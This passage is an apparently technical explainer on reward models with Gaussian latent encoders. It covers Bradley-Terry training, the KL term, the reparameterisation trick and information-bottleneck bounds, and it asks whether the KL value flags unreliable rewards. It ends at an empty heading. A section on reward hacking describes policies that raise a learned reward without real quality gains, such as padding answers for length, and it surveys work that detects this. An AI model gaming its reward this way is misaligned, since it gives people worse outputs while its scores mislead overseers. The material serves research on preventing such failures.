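# Gaussian latent encoders in reward models and what their KL term says about uncertainty

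## Reward models, Gaussian latents and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model gives a language model's response a numerical score that stands in for a person's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on human comparisons between responses and then use its score as the target for further training of the language model. Most reward models output only the score. In some, an encoder network turns the input into a Gaussian distribution over a hidden vector, called the latent, and a second part computes the score from that vector. During training, a penalty called the KL term pulls the encoder's Gaussian toward a fixed prior, a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Whether the width of the encoder's Gaussian or the size of the penalty indicates how far to trust the score depends on the kind of uncertainty in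 question and on what the KL term measures.

### Learning a score from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes RLHF as three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good answers from people to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. Comparisons are useful because there is rarely one correct answer for qualities such as tone or safety, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

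In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check recent sources. For each comparison, the reward model receives only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. The record doesn't include the annotator's reason, which could have been the correct name, the word of caution or the greater length.

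To build the reward model, a developer usually takes a pretrained language model, removes its final output layer and puts in a layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first response, $y_w$, to the second, $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

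Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The training loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of a score. A reward of 7 can be interpreted only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

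The language model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The subtracted term is the policy KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the penalty's strength. A program can check the answers to some mathematics and programming tasks, so a developer doesn't need a learned reward for them, but no such program exists for helpfulness or tone.

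### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the learned reward while how well the outputs match people's actual preferences stays the same or gets worse. Usually the score and real quality rise together at first, then the score keeps rising while quality stalls and later falls. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the first careful measurements of this pattern to Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who found that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably with the amount of optimisation.

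Reward model errors can mislead training even when the policy has no strategy for exploiting them. Suppose that each score equals the true quality of a response plus an error, and that the errors average out to zero over the training data. Picking the highest-scoring of a thousand responses will still favour responses with positive errors. Reinforcement learning applies this selection repeatedly, and it also changes which responses the policy produces. As Liu and colleagues point out, the trained policy may produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show how well it scores those. A reward model can therefore predict fresh human labels well and still fail once a policy is trained against it.

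A single score doesn't show whether a response resembles the training data. A response of a familiar kind and one unlike anything in the training data can both score 4.2. The Bradley-Terry probability doesn't reliably show the difference either, because it is computed only from the scores of the two responses being compared. A probability of 0.51 does indicate doubt about which response is better, but when the network extrapolates badly, it can produce a wide margin between the scores as easily as a narrow one, and a wide margin puts the probability close to 0 or 1.

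### Data uncertainty, model uncertainty and confident error

Doubt about a reward has at least two sources. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is doubt that remains however much data there is. Suppose half of the annotators want a detailed answer to a familiar kind of question and half want a short one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that, with ordinary training on a divided population, the Bradley-Terry model rates both answers as equally likely to win. That probability of 0.5 is a correct forecast of the next label, and another ten thousand labels would not change it. Disagreement on this scale is not rare. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's widely used dataset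 of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited or unrepresentative training data. Suppose the training comparisons include ordinary prose answers but no legal contracts, and the policy starts writing contracts. People might agree entirely about which contract is better, but the reward model would still be uncertain because it has no training data on contracts. Training it on comparisons between contracts would remove that uncertainty.

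The common way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their outputs differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this with ten reward models, all starting from Gemma-2B-IT and trained on the same preference data. Given the same pairs of responses, the models differed substantially in the gap between their scores for the accepted and rejected responses. The gap is the right thing to compare because two reward models whose scores differ by a constant predict the same preferences. The test pairs came from a standard benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning prompts, so model uncertainty can matter even on ordinary prompts.

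The appendix of *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, gives the split between the two sources exactly. Let the label be 1 if a person prefers answer A to answer B. The total variance of the label is then the variance of the predicted probabilities across plausible reward models, plus the average of the label noise $p(1-p)$ that each of them predicts. The disagreement across models is model uncertainty and the average noise is data uncertainty. Two reward models are enough to show how this works:

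| Situation | Predicted probability that A wins | Disagreement between the models | Average label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, annotators split 50/50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Kind of answer absent from training | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Misleading cue favours A, people prefer B | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |

In both the split case and the unfamiliar case, the average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The two cases differ only in how that variance is divided between the columns, and a single reward model cannot provide that division.

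The last row is a confident error, in which both models firmly agree because they have learned the same wrong thing. The standard example is length. Annotators often prefer longer answers, partly because length looks like thoroughness, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead of thoroughness. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes work by Singhal and co-workers in which responses grew longer during training, through repetition and empty phrases, and length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains. It also describes reward models for step-by-step reasoning that gave longer steps higher scores when the logic had not changed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure reward misgeneralisation and treats it as a main cause of reward hacking.

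In principle, a confident error could show up as model uncertainty. The South African example fits both a reward function that gives high scores to correct names and one that gives high scores to long answers, so a learner that treated both as possible would be uncertain about a long answer with the wrong name. In practice, reward models that share a starting network and a dataset can all learn the same shortcut. More of the same kind of data will not help, because the developer needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

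This matters for any scheme that uses uncertainty as a safeguard. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures one source of uncertainty by the disagreement among several value-estimating networks and the other by the spread of repeated human ratings. It gives less weight to actions for which these measures are high. The method explicitly assumes that some function of the measured uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. A shared preference for length violates that assumption, because the error is large where both measures are small.

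### KL divergence and mutual information

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it, we draw many values from the first distribution, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each value is under the first than under the second, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Swapping the distributions generally changes the result.

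Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of the two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Its meaning depends on which two variables are chosen. *RewardUQ* gives a second version of its split in which model uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters, which is about 0.37 nats for the unfamiliar answer in the table. Training a latent as an information bottleneck instead aims for high mutual information between the latent and the preference label and low mutual information between the latent and the input, so that the latent keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest.

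For a Gaussian encoder the KL divergence to the prior has a short formula. In one dimension, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point $z$ is

$$-\tfrac12 \ln \sigma^2 - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

Over draws from the encoder's Gaussian, $(z-\mu)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ and $z^2$ averages $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. Substituting these gives

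$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The encoder treats the latent dimensions as independent, so the KL term for an input is the sum of this expression over all dimensions. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Implementations often have the network output $\ln\sigma^2$, which keeps the variance positive without any further constraint. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) does this in its encoder.

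| Mean | Standard deviation | KL to the standard Gaussian (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

A displaced mean and a very narrow distribution can give the same KL value, so the cause can't be identified from the value alone. A large KL term also doesn't mean that the latent is vague, because shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises the term more than doubling it from 1 to 2 does. The term is summed over dimensions, so it also grows with their number. If a latent has 128 dimensions with variance 1 and every mean lies 0.3 from zero, the KL term is about 5.8, though no single dimension looks unusual.

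### The KL term and the policy KL penalty

Both penalties use KL divergence, and both can appear in one project, sometimes under the same symbol. They compare different things:

| | KL term | Policy KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First distribution | The encoder's Gaussian over the latent for one input | The policy's distribution over responses to a prompt |
| Second distribution | The standard Gaussian prior | The reference model's distribution over responses |
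| When it applies | While the reward model trains | While the policy trains against the reward model |
| What it restrains | How far the latent's distribution departs from the prior | How far the language model drifts from its starting point |

*VRM* contains both the KL term and the policy KL penalty. It uses $\beta$ for the weight of the policy KL penalty and gives the KL term no separate weight, whereas the federated method uses $\beta$ for the weight of the KL term. Here $\beta$ means the weight of the KL term, and $\tau$ the weight of the policy KL penalty. If a value in a training log is labeled only "KL", readers should check which of the two it is, because they are not interchangeable. For example, a policy can rephrase its answers so heavily that the policy KL penalty rises sharply while the encoder maps the new wording to much the same latents as the old.

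### Encoding a response or encoding a person

The Gaussian latent appears in two designs. The information-bottleneck reward model of *InfoRM* (2024) encodes each response together with its prompt, so each response gets its own Gaussian. Variational preference learning (Poddar et al.) encodes a set of one person's past choices, and the reward model uses the resulting latent to fit its scores to that person's taste. A wide Gaussian expresses uncertainty about the response in the first design and about the person in the second, and neither necessarily means that the score is uncertain. For both designs, the practical question is whether the latent shows when the reward is unreliable. To do that, a measure would have to distinguish an unfamiliar kind of answer from a familiar one that people disagree about, and it would be more useful if it also reacted to high scores that rest on padding. The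 training loss has a term for predicting human choices and a term that penalizes distance from the prior, but none for either of these tasks.

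## Building a reward model that encodes each response as a Gaussian

The last layer of an ordinary reward model converts the language model's hidden vector straight into a score. To give the model a Gaussian latent, *InfoRM* replaces this layer with two small networks. An encoder head converts the hidden vector into the means and standard deviations of the latent's Gaussian, and a decoder converts a latent from that Gaussian into a reward. The language model and the encoder head together make up the encoder. The 2025 extension by Miao and colleagues uses the same architecture and loss with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

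### From text to means and standard deviations

Training starts from the SFT model without its output layer. For each comparison, the language model runs separately on the prompt with the chosen response and the prompt with the rejected response. Each Gaussian therefore depends only on the prompt and its own response, so the trained model can score a single response during reinforcement learning.

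The language model outputs one hidden vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Each vector depends on its own token and all earlier ones, so the vector at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt and response. Reward models usually take their score from that position. The pseudocode in *InfoRM* runs the encoder head and decoder on every hidden vector, then calls an undefined function, `extract_reward`. A developer who writes this function should compute the KL term at the same position as the reward, because the latents at other positions do not affect the score.

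The encoder head is a single linear layer that outputs $K$ means and $K$ standard deviations for a $K$-dimensional latent. The pseudocode's default is $K = 128$. On Llama2-7B, whose hidden vectors have 4,096 entries, this gives the head about a million weights, compared with seven billion in the language model. The decoder is a multilayer perceptron, a short stack of linear layers with simple nonlinear functions between them, and it has $K$ inputs and one output.

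Treating the latent dimensions as independent keeps the encoder's output small, because a full covariance matrix for 128 dimensions would take 8,256 numbers instead of 128. The independence applies only within the Gaussian for a single response, so the means of two dimensions can still be correlated across responses.

A linear layer can output negative numbers, but a standard deviation can't be negative. Miao and colleagues square the second half of the output to get the variances. Negative outputs are then harmless, because symmetric noise has the same distribution whether it is multiplied by −0.5 or 0.5. Outputs close to zero are a bigger problem, since the KL term contains $-\ln\sigma^2$. If every standard deviation were 0.01 at the start of training, each dimension would add about 4.1 nats and a 128-dimensional latent would add about 525, while the comparison loss of a model that guesses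 at random is only 0.69.

Outputting $\ln\sigma^2$ instead avoids this problem, because an output near zero then gives a standard deviation near 1 and the encoder starts close to the prior. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), which derives the losses of a family of such models, uses this convention. The two conventions are easy to mix up when one project reuses another's code. An output of 0.5 means a standard deviation of 0.5 if it is read as $\sigma$ and about 1.28 if it is read as $\ln\sigma^2$, and the program runs without an error either way.

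### Drawing a latent that gradients can pass through

The program next draws a latent from the Gaussian. It does this by drawing a vector of noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computing, in each dimension,

$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon.$$

The result has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, just like a number drawn directly from that Gaussian, but computing it this way lets the comparison loss train the encoder. Gradient descent depends on how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, which is calculated by multiplying derivatives backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation. If a random number generator returned the value 1.4, no derivative would connect that number to the mean and standard deviation behind it, so the comparison loss could train the decoder but not the encoder.

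In the formula above, the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on any weight. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $\mu$ is 1, and with respect to $\sigma$ it is $\epsilon$. The gradient of the loss therefore passes through the latent to the encoder head and on to the language model. This way of sampling is called the reparameterisation trick.

Another way to get gradients through a random draw is to multiply the loss by the derivative of the draw's log probability. Reinforcement learning on text relies on this method because tokens are discrete and can't be written as a mean plus noise. For a Gaussian latent, it is usually much noisier than differentiating $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$. For example, the derivative of the average of $z$ with respect to $\mu$ is exactly 1. With a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, differentiating $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ gives 1 on every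 draw, while the log-probability method gives estimates that average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 2.8.

Ideally, the comparison loss would be averaged over all possible noise, but *InfoRM* uses one noise vector per response to save computation. The gradient from a single draw is inexact but correct on average, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can train such a network, as *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains.

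The chosen and rejected responses need separate noise vectors, but a single misplaced call to the random number generator can make them share one. If they did, and the reward were the first coordinate of the latent, the difference between the rewards would be $(\mu_w - \mu_l) + (\sigma_w - \sigma_l)\epsilon$, where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. The encoder could then cancel the noise by giving both responses the same standard deviation, and the noise would no longer limit what the latent conveys about the preference.

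### The loss for one comparison

With $g$ for the decoder, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(g(z_w) - g(z_l)\big) + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big).$$

Here $\sigma(\cdot)$ with a bracket is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, not a standard deviation. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss, computed from noisy latents. The second is the KL term of each response, weighted by $\beta$. In pseudocode, one training step looks like this:

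```
def encode(prompt, response):
    h = language_model(prompt + response)   # hidden vector, last token
    mean, sd = split(encoder_head(h))       # K numbers each
    return mean, sd

def kl(mean, sd):
    return sum(0.5 * (mean**2 + sd**2 - 1 - log(sd**2)))

mean_w, sd_w = encode(prompt, chosen)
mean_l, sd_l = encode(prompt, rejected)

z_w = mean_w + sd_w * standard_normal(K)
z_l = mean_l + sd_l * standard_normal(K)    # fresh noise

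margin  = decoder(z_w) - decoder(z_l)
penalty = kl(mean_w, sd_w) + kl(mean_l, sd_l)
loss    = -log_sigmoid(margin) + beta * penalty

update_all_weights(loss)
```

The function `kl` sums over the dimensions, as the formula requires. Some implementations average over them instead, which is a common source of error. With 128 dimensions, an averaged penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is as weak as a summed one at $\beta \approx 0.0008$, so a value of $\beta$ from one codebase may have a very different effect in another.

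The sign of the first term, the preference term, also needs care. The main equation in *InfoRM* gives a quantity to maximise, so it subtracts the penalty from a log probability. The pseudocode gives a loss to minimise and adds the penalty to the preference term, so that term must be the negative log probability. A developer who used the equation's definition in the pseudocode would train the model to prefer the rejected responses.

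Otherwise, the model is trained much like an ordinary reward model. *InfoRM* uses batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000005, and goes through the comparison data only once to limit overfitting.

### One comparison worked by hand

Suppose a latent has two dimensions and the decoder returns the first coordinate as the reward. The second coordinate does not affect the reward, so we can ignore its noise.

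| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Means | (1.2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Standard deviations | (0.5, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| Noise, first dimension | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Reward | 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 | −0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.7 |
| KL, first dimension | 1.038 | 0.271 |
| KL, second dimension | 0 | 0.045 |

The margin between the rewards is 2.1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.89. The negative logarithm of that probability is 0.116. The KL terms sum to 1.35, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they add 0.135. The total loss is 0.25, and more than half of it comes from the KL penalty.

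Raising the chosen response's first mean would lower the comparison loss at a rate of 0.109 per unit but raise the weighted penalty at a rate of 0.12. The penalty's gradient is slightly larger, so the training step moves this mean slightly towards zero, although that makes the correct prediction a little less certain. For the rejected response's first mean, the comparison loss has the larger gradient, so the step moves that mean further below zero. The rejected response's second mean, 0.3, does not affect the reward, so only the penalty acts on it directly, pulling it towards zero.

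The effect of the comparison loss on the standard deviations depends on the noise. In this draw, the chosen response's noise was positive and helped the prediction, so a larger standard deviation would lower the comparison loss. If the noise had been −0.4, a larger standard deviation would have raised the loss, and somewhat faster. Averaged over many draws, the comparison loss is lower with less noise. For this pair, the average is about 0.23 with the noise and would be 0.18 without it. The penalty pushes the standard deviations up here, because it is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.

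Training settles on a width that balances these two pressures. If the reward changes steeply along a dimension, noise there changes the reward a lot, so the Gaussian becomes narrow. Noise has no effect on the reward in a dimension the decoder ignores, so the KL term brings the standard deviation to 1. The width therefore depends on how the decoder uses the dimension and on $\beta$, not on the error in the reward.

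### The origin in the variational information bottleneck

The loss comes from work on classification. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a network's encoding $Z$ of an input $X$ as an information bottleneck for a label $Y$. The goal is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

Naftali Tishby and co-workers proposed this trade-off in 1999, but mutual information between high-dimensional variables is generally very hard to compute. Alemi and colleagues therefore replaced the objective with a lower bound that a neural network can optimise by gradient descent.

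The prediction half of the bound works as follows. If $p(y \mid z)$ is the true probability of the label given the encoding, then

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(y \mid z)\big],$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how unpredictable it is before anyone looks at the encoding. Nobody knows the true probability, so the decoder's own prediction $q(y \mid z)$ takes its place. On average, a wrong set of probabilities gives a lower log probability to what actually happens than the true set does, and so the substitution can only lower the right-hand side. The entropy depends only on the data. Lowering the average comparison loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the information that the latent carries about the label. If the two responses appear in random order, the label has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an average comparison loss of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.19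 nats. The guarantee holds for data like the comparisons on which the developer measures the loss, and says nothing about other text.

The compression half of the objective uses the KL term, whose average is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$. After both substitutions and a change of sign, the objective becomes the comparison loss plus $\beta$ times the KL term.

*InfoRM* adapts this to comparisons, where each label belongs to a pair of responses rather than a single input. The encoder handles the responses separately, so the encoding of a pair is the two latents side by side. Because KL divergence adds up over independent parts, the loss contains one KL term for each response. The decoder's prediction for the pair is the Bradley-Terry probability.

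The derivation in *InfoRM* also starts from a slightly different goal than the final loss. It penalises only the information that the latent $S$ carries about the text $X$ once the preference label $Y$ is known, $I(X;S \mid Y)$. The next line replaces this with the full $I(X;S)$, which is larger by exactly the information that the latent carries about the label, so the final loss penalises useful information as well. At $\beta = 0.1$ this makes little difference, since the original goal is equivalent to giving prediction a weight of 1.1 instead of 1.

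According to *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), Tishby and co-workers put $\beta$ on the prediction term, and Alemi and colleagues later moved it to the compression term. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* keeps $\beta$ on the prediction term, so a larger value there means less compression. A $\beta$ of 10 in that paper sets the same balance as 0.1 in *InfoRM*.

Most of this design is shared with the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a Gaussian latent and then reconstructs it. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* reports that Alemi and co-workers derived the autoencoder as a special case of their method, where the label is the input itself and $\beta$ is 1. The reward model and the autoencoder use the same sampling step and Gaussian KL formula, so a developer can reuse tested code for them.

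Later reward models have kept this construction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies it to the causal latent, the part of the representation meant to hold what determines the reward. It defines compression relative to the language model's embedding of the text rather than the text itself, but the loss has the same form, with a Bradley-Terry term and one KL term for each of the two responses.

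### Scoring a response after training

During training the reward is random, because each pass through the model uses new noise. Once the model is in use, the developer can set the noise to zero and decode the mean, decode one sample, or decode many samples and average the results.

Scoring each response from the mean of its Gaussian gives the same reward every time. In the worked example, the rewards are 1.2 and −0.4, so the margin is 1.6 and the chosen response has a probability of 0.83. With one sample per response, the margin varies around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.78, and the rejected response gets the higher score in about 2% of cases. Averaging the rewards over many samples gives 1.2 and −0.4 again. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.81 rather than 0.83, because small or negative margins lower the average more than unusually large margins raise it.

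The average reward equals the reward at the mean here only because the decoder is linear. The two can differ if the decoder is a multilayer perceptron, which can be nonlinear. Suppose part of the perceptron is a ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. For a latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, decoding the mean gives 0, while the average over samples is about 0.40. Two responses with the same mean but different widths can therefore rank differently depending on the scoring method. How often this happens depends on the trained decoder, and a developer can measure it by scoring a held-out set both ways.

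Sampling many latents takes little extra computation because the language model processes the text only once. The decoder, which has a few thousand to a few hundred thousand weights, is the only part that runs again for each sample. The sampled rewards all come from one trained reward model, so their spread shows only how the encoder's noise affects the decoder's output. An error bar based on this spread would not measure model uncertainty.

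Selecting responses by score favours those that the reward model overrates, and scoring each response with a single sample adds to these errors. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of a thousand single-sample scores for the same response will typically be about 1.6 above the average. In reinforcement learning, the noise mostly averages out over many updates, but it still makes each update less precise.

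The published descriptions of InfoRM don't specify which option its code uses. In the derivation in *InfoRM*, the reward formula includes the noise, which would mean one sample per score. The pseudocode has separate functions for training and for scoring responses during reinforcement learning, but both get the latent from the same helper, `get_representation`, whose code isn't shown. The helper might sample on every call, or it might return the mean when the model is not in training. The pseudocode from Miao and colleagues also omits this detail. Their formula for a response's latent during reinforcement learning leaves out the noise that appears in the training formula, which suggests that they use the mean, but they don't state that they set the noise to zero.

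Using sampled latents instead of their means affects both the reward and any measure of how far a response lies from a reference set in the latent space, including the one that Miao and colleagues use to detect reward hacking, because sampled latents are more spread out. Anyone who reuses the released code should read the helper function first. A quick test is to score one response twice in evaluation mode without resetting the random seed. If the two scores differ by more than rounding error, the model is probably sampling. For a new implementation, the mean is the safer default because the score is reproducible and selection can't favor a response whose score is high only because of sampling noise.

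## Reading the KL term as information about the input

A reward model with a Gaussian latent can output a KL term for every response it scores, with almost no extra computation. Work on information bottlenecks uses this number to measure how much the latent reveals about the input. This interpretation is correct for an average over many inputs, up to a gap that a developer can partly measure. But a warning about a particular reward has to use the value for a single response, where the interpretation can be wrong.

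### The average KL term

Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the encoder's Gaussian for input $x$, and $\varphi(z)$ the prior. The average latent distribution $p(z)$ describes the latents of a whole population of inputs: pick an input at random, then draw a latent from its Gaussian. For any input and any latent,

$$\ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\varphi(z)} = \ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)} + \ln\frac{p(z)}{\varphi(z)},$$

because $p(z)$ cancels on the right. Now take the average over inputs and latents. The left side becomes the average KL term. The first logarithm on the right compares how probable the latent is for this input with how probable it is overall, so its average is the mutual information between input and latent. The average of the last logarithm is the KL divergence from the average latent distribution to the prior. Therefore

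$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\varphi(z))\big] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,\varphi(z)).$$

The last term is the gap between the average KL term and the mutual information. It is never negative, so the average KL term is an upper bound on the mutual information. Menon, Blei and Vondrick (2022), in *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse*, trace this way of splitting the KL term to Hoffman and Johnson (2016). *Information bottleneck through variational glasses* (2019) derives the same identity for bottleneck models, and *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses it to analyse a recent text generator.

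Alemi and colleagues replace $p(z)$ with an approximate distribution in their bottleneck loss because $p(z)$ can be hard to compute. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the average KL term the rate, a name from data compression. It is the number of extra bits (or nats) needed to transmit the encoder's latents with a code designed for the prior. If the prior matches the latents poorly, the code is wasteful and the rate goes up, even though the latents contain no more information than before.

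For example, suppose there are two equally common inputs and the latent has one dimension. The encoder gives the inputs means of 0.8 and −0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each input then has a KL term of 0.51 nats. Numerical integration gives a mutual information of 0.47 nats, so the gap is only 0.04. Adding 2 to both means leaves the inputs exactly as easy to tell apart, so the mutual information is still 0.47 nats, but the average KL term rises to 2.51 nats and the gap grows to 2.04.

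Training discourages such a shift, because the encoder can remove it by changing one bias and the decoder can compensate. In *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, the prior is trainable, and training it with the rest of the model fixed means fitting it to the average latent distribution. *InfoRM* keeps the prior fixed, so only the encoder can close the gap, which it does for the training comparisons. The identity holds for any population, but both terms on the right change with the population. If a policy's new responses all have latents displaced in the same direction, the larger gap raises the average KL term without any increase in information.

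A developer who wants the two parts separately has to estimate one of them. Menon and colleagues draw latents for inputs from the dataset, estimate the gap from those draws, and subtract it from the average KL term. They note that the result is biased. Sample size also limits the result. A latent can at most identify which of $N$ inputs it came from, so a calculation that treats 1,000 sampled responses as the whole population cannot give more than $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, of information about the input, though a 128-dimensional latent may well contain more.

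A cheaper check needs only the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the latents in each dimension, taken over the whole population. Among distributions with a given mean and variance, the Gaussian has the smallest KL divergence to the prior, so the gap is at least

$$\sum_{\text{dimensions}} \tfrac12\left(m^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\right).$$

In the shifted example, $m$ is 2 and $v$ is 1, so the minimum gap is 2.0, and the actual gap is 2.04. Subtracting the minimum from the average KL term of 2.51 leaves 0.51, a much tighter upper bound on the information.

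### Information conditional on the label

The KL term also bounds the conditional information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ from which the derivation in *InfoRM* starts, where $Y$ is the preference label. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, give the reason for bottleneck models in general. The information that the latent carries about the text and label together can be split in two ways:

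$$I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y\mid X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X\mid Y).$$

The encoder receives the text and never the label. Once the text is known, the latent can therefore reveal nothing further about the label, and $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ is zero. Rearranging gives

$$I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z) \le \text{average KL term}.$$

The average summed KL term for the two responses in a comparison has three parts: the information that *InfoRM* aims to penalise, the information about the label, and the gap. The label can account for at most 0.69 nats, but the gap has no upper limit. Using pairs adds to the gap because the prior treats the two latents as independent, while the latents of two responses to the same prompt usually have something in common.

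The comparison loss gives a lower bound on the information the latents carry about the text. In the earlier example, the average loss of 0.5 means they carry at least 0.19 nats about the label, and so at least that much about the text. If the two KL terms sum to 6 nats on average, the information about the text is between 0.19 and 6 nats. A developer who treats the 6 as a measurement of that information could overstate it by a factor of about thirty.

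*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) gives a tighter bound on the conditional quantity by replacing the single prior with a learned distribution $b(z\mid y)$ that predicts the latent from the label. For image classification, Fischer and Alemi use a simple version that learns one mean per class. A reward model could have one reference distribution for chosen responses and another for rejected ones. After training, however, a new response from the policy would have no label, so the developer would not know which reference to measure it against.

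### From an average to one response

The identity for the average has a counterpart for a single input:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\varphi) = \mathrm{KL}(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{p(z)}{\varphi(z)}\right].$$

The first term on the right measures how much this input's latents differ from the population's, and its average is the mutual information. The second term averages to the gap, but for an individual input it can be large, small or negative. In the shifted example, the encoder's means for the two inputs are 2.8 and 1.2, and their KL terms are 4.1 and 0.9 nats. Each input contributes 0.47 nats to the mutual information, so the difference between their KL terms comes entirely from the prior's location.

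The order can even reverse. Suppose that 99% of responses get a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the remaining 1%, a rare kind of response, get the prior itself. The KL term is 2.3 for the common responses and 0 for the rare ones. If the average latent distribution replaces the prior in the KL term, the values become about 0.01 and 3.7. An alarm on high values of the original KL term would flag the common responses and miss the rare ones. Training would normally move an encoder away from this state, because almost all of its penalty is gap. But the loss contains only the total penalty, and the average gap can be small even when the error is large for a kind of response that makes up 1% of the data.

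*InfoRM* also gives a theoretical argument for limiting information. Its appendix states a theorem, citing an earlier work for the proof, that uses the mutual information between input and latent to bound the expected difference between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The bound applies to an average over the distribution that produced the comparisons, not to individual responses or to responses from a policy that has moved away from that distribution. The formula as printed also takes the square root of a term proportional to the logarithm of the mutual information. When the mutual information is below 1 nat, the logarithm is negative and the formula has no real value.

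### Different Gaussians behind similar KL values

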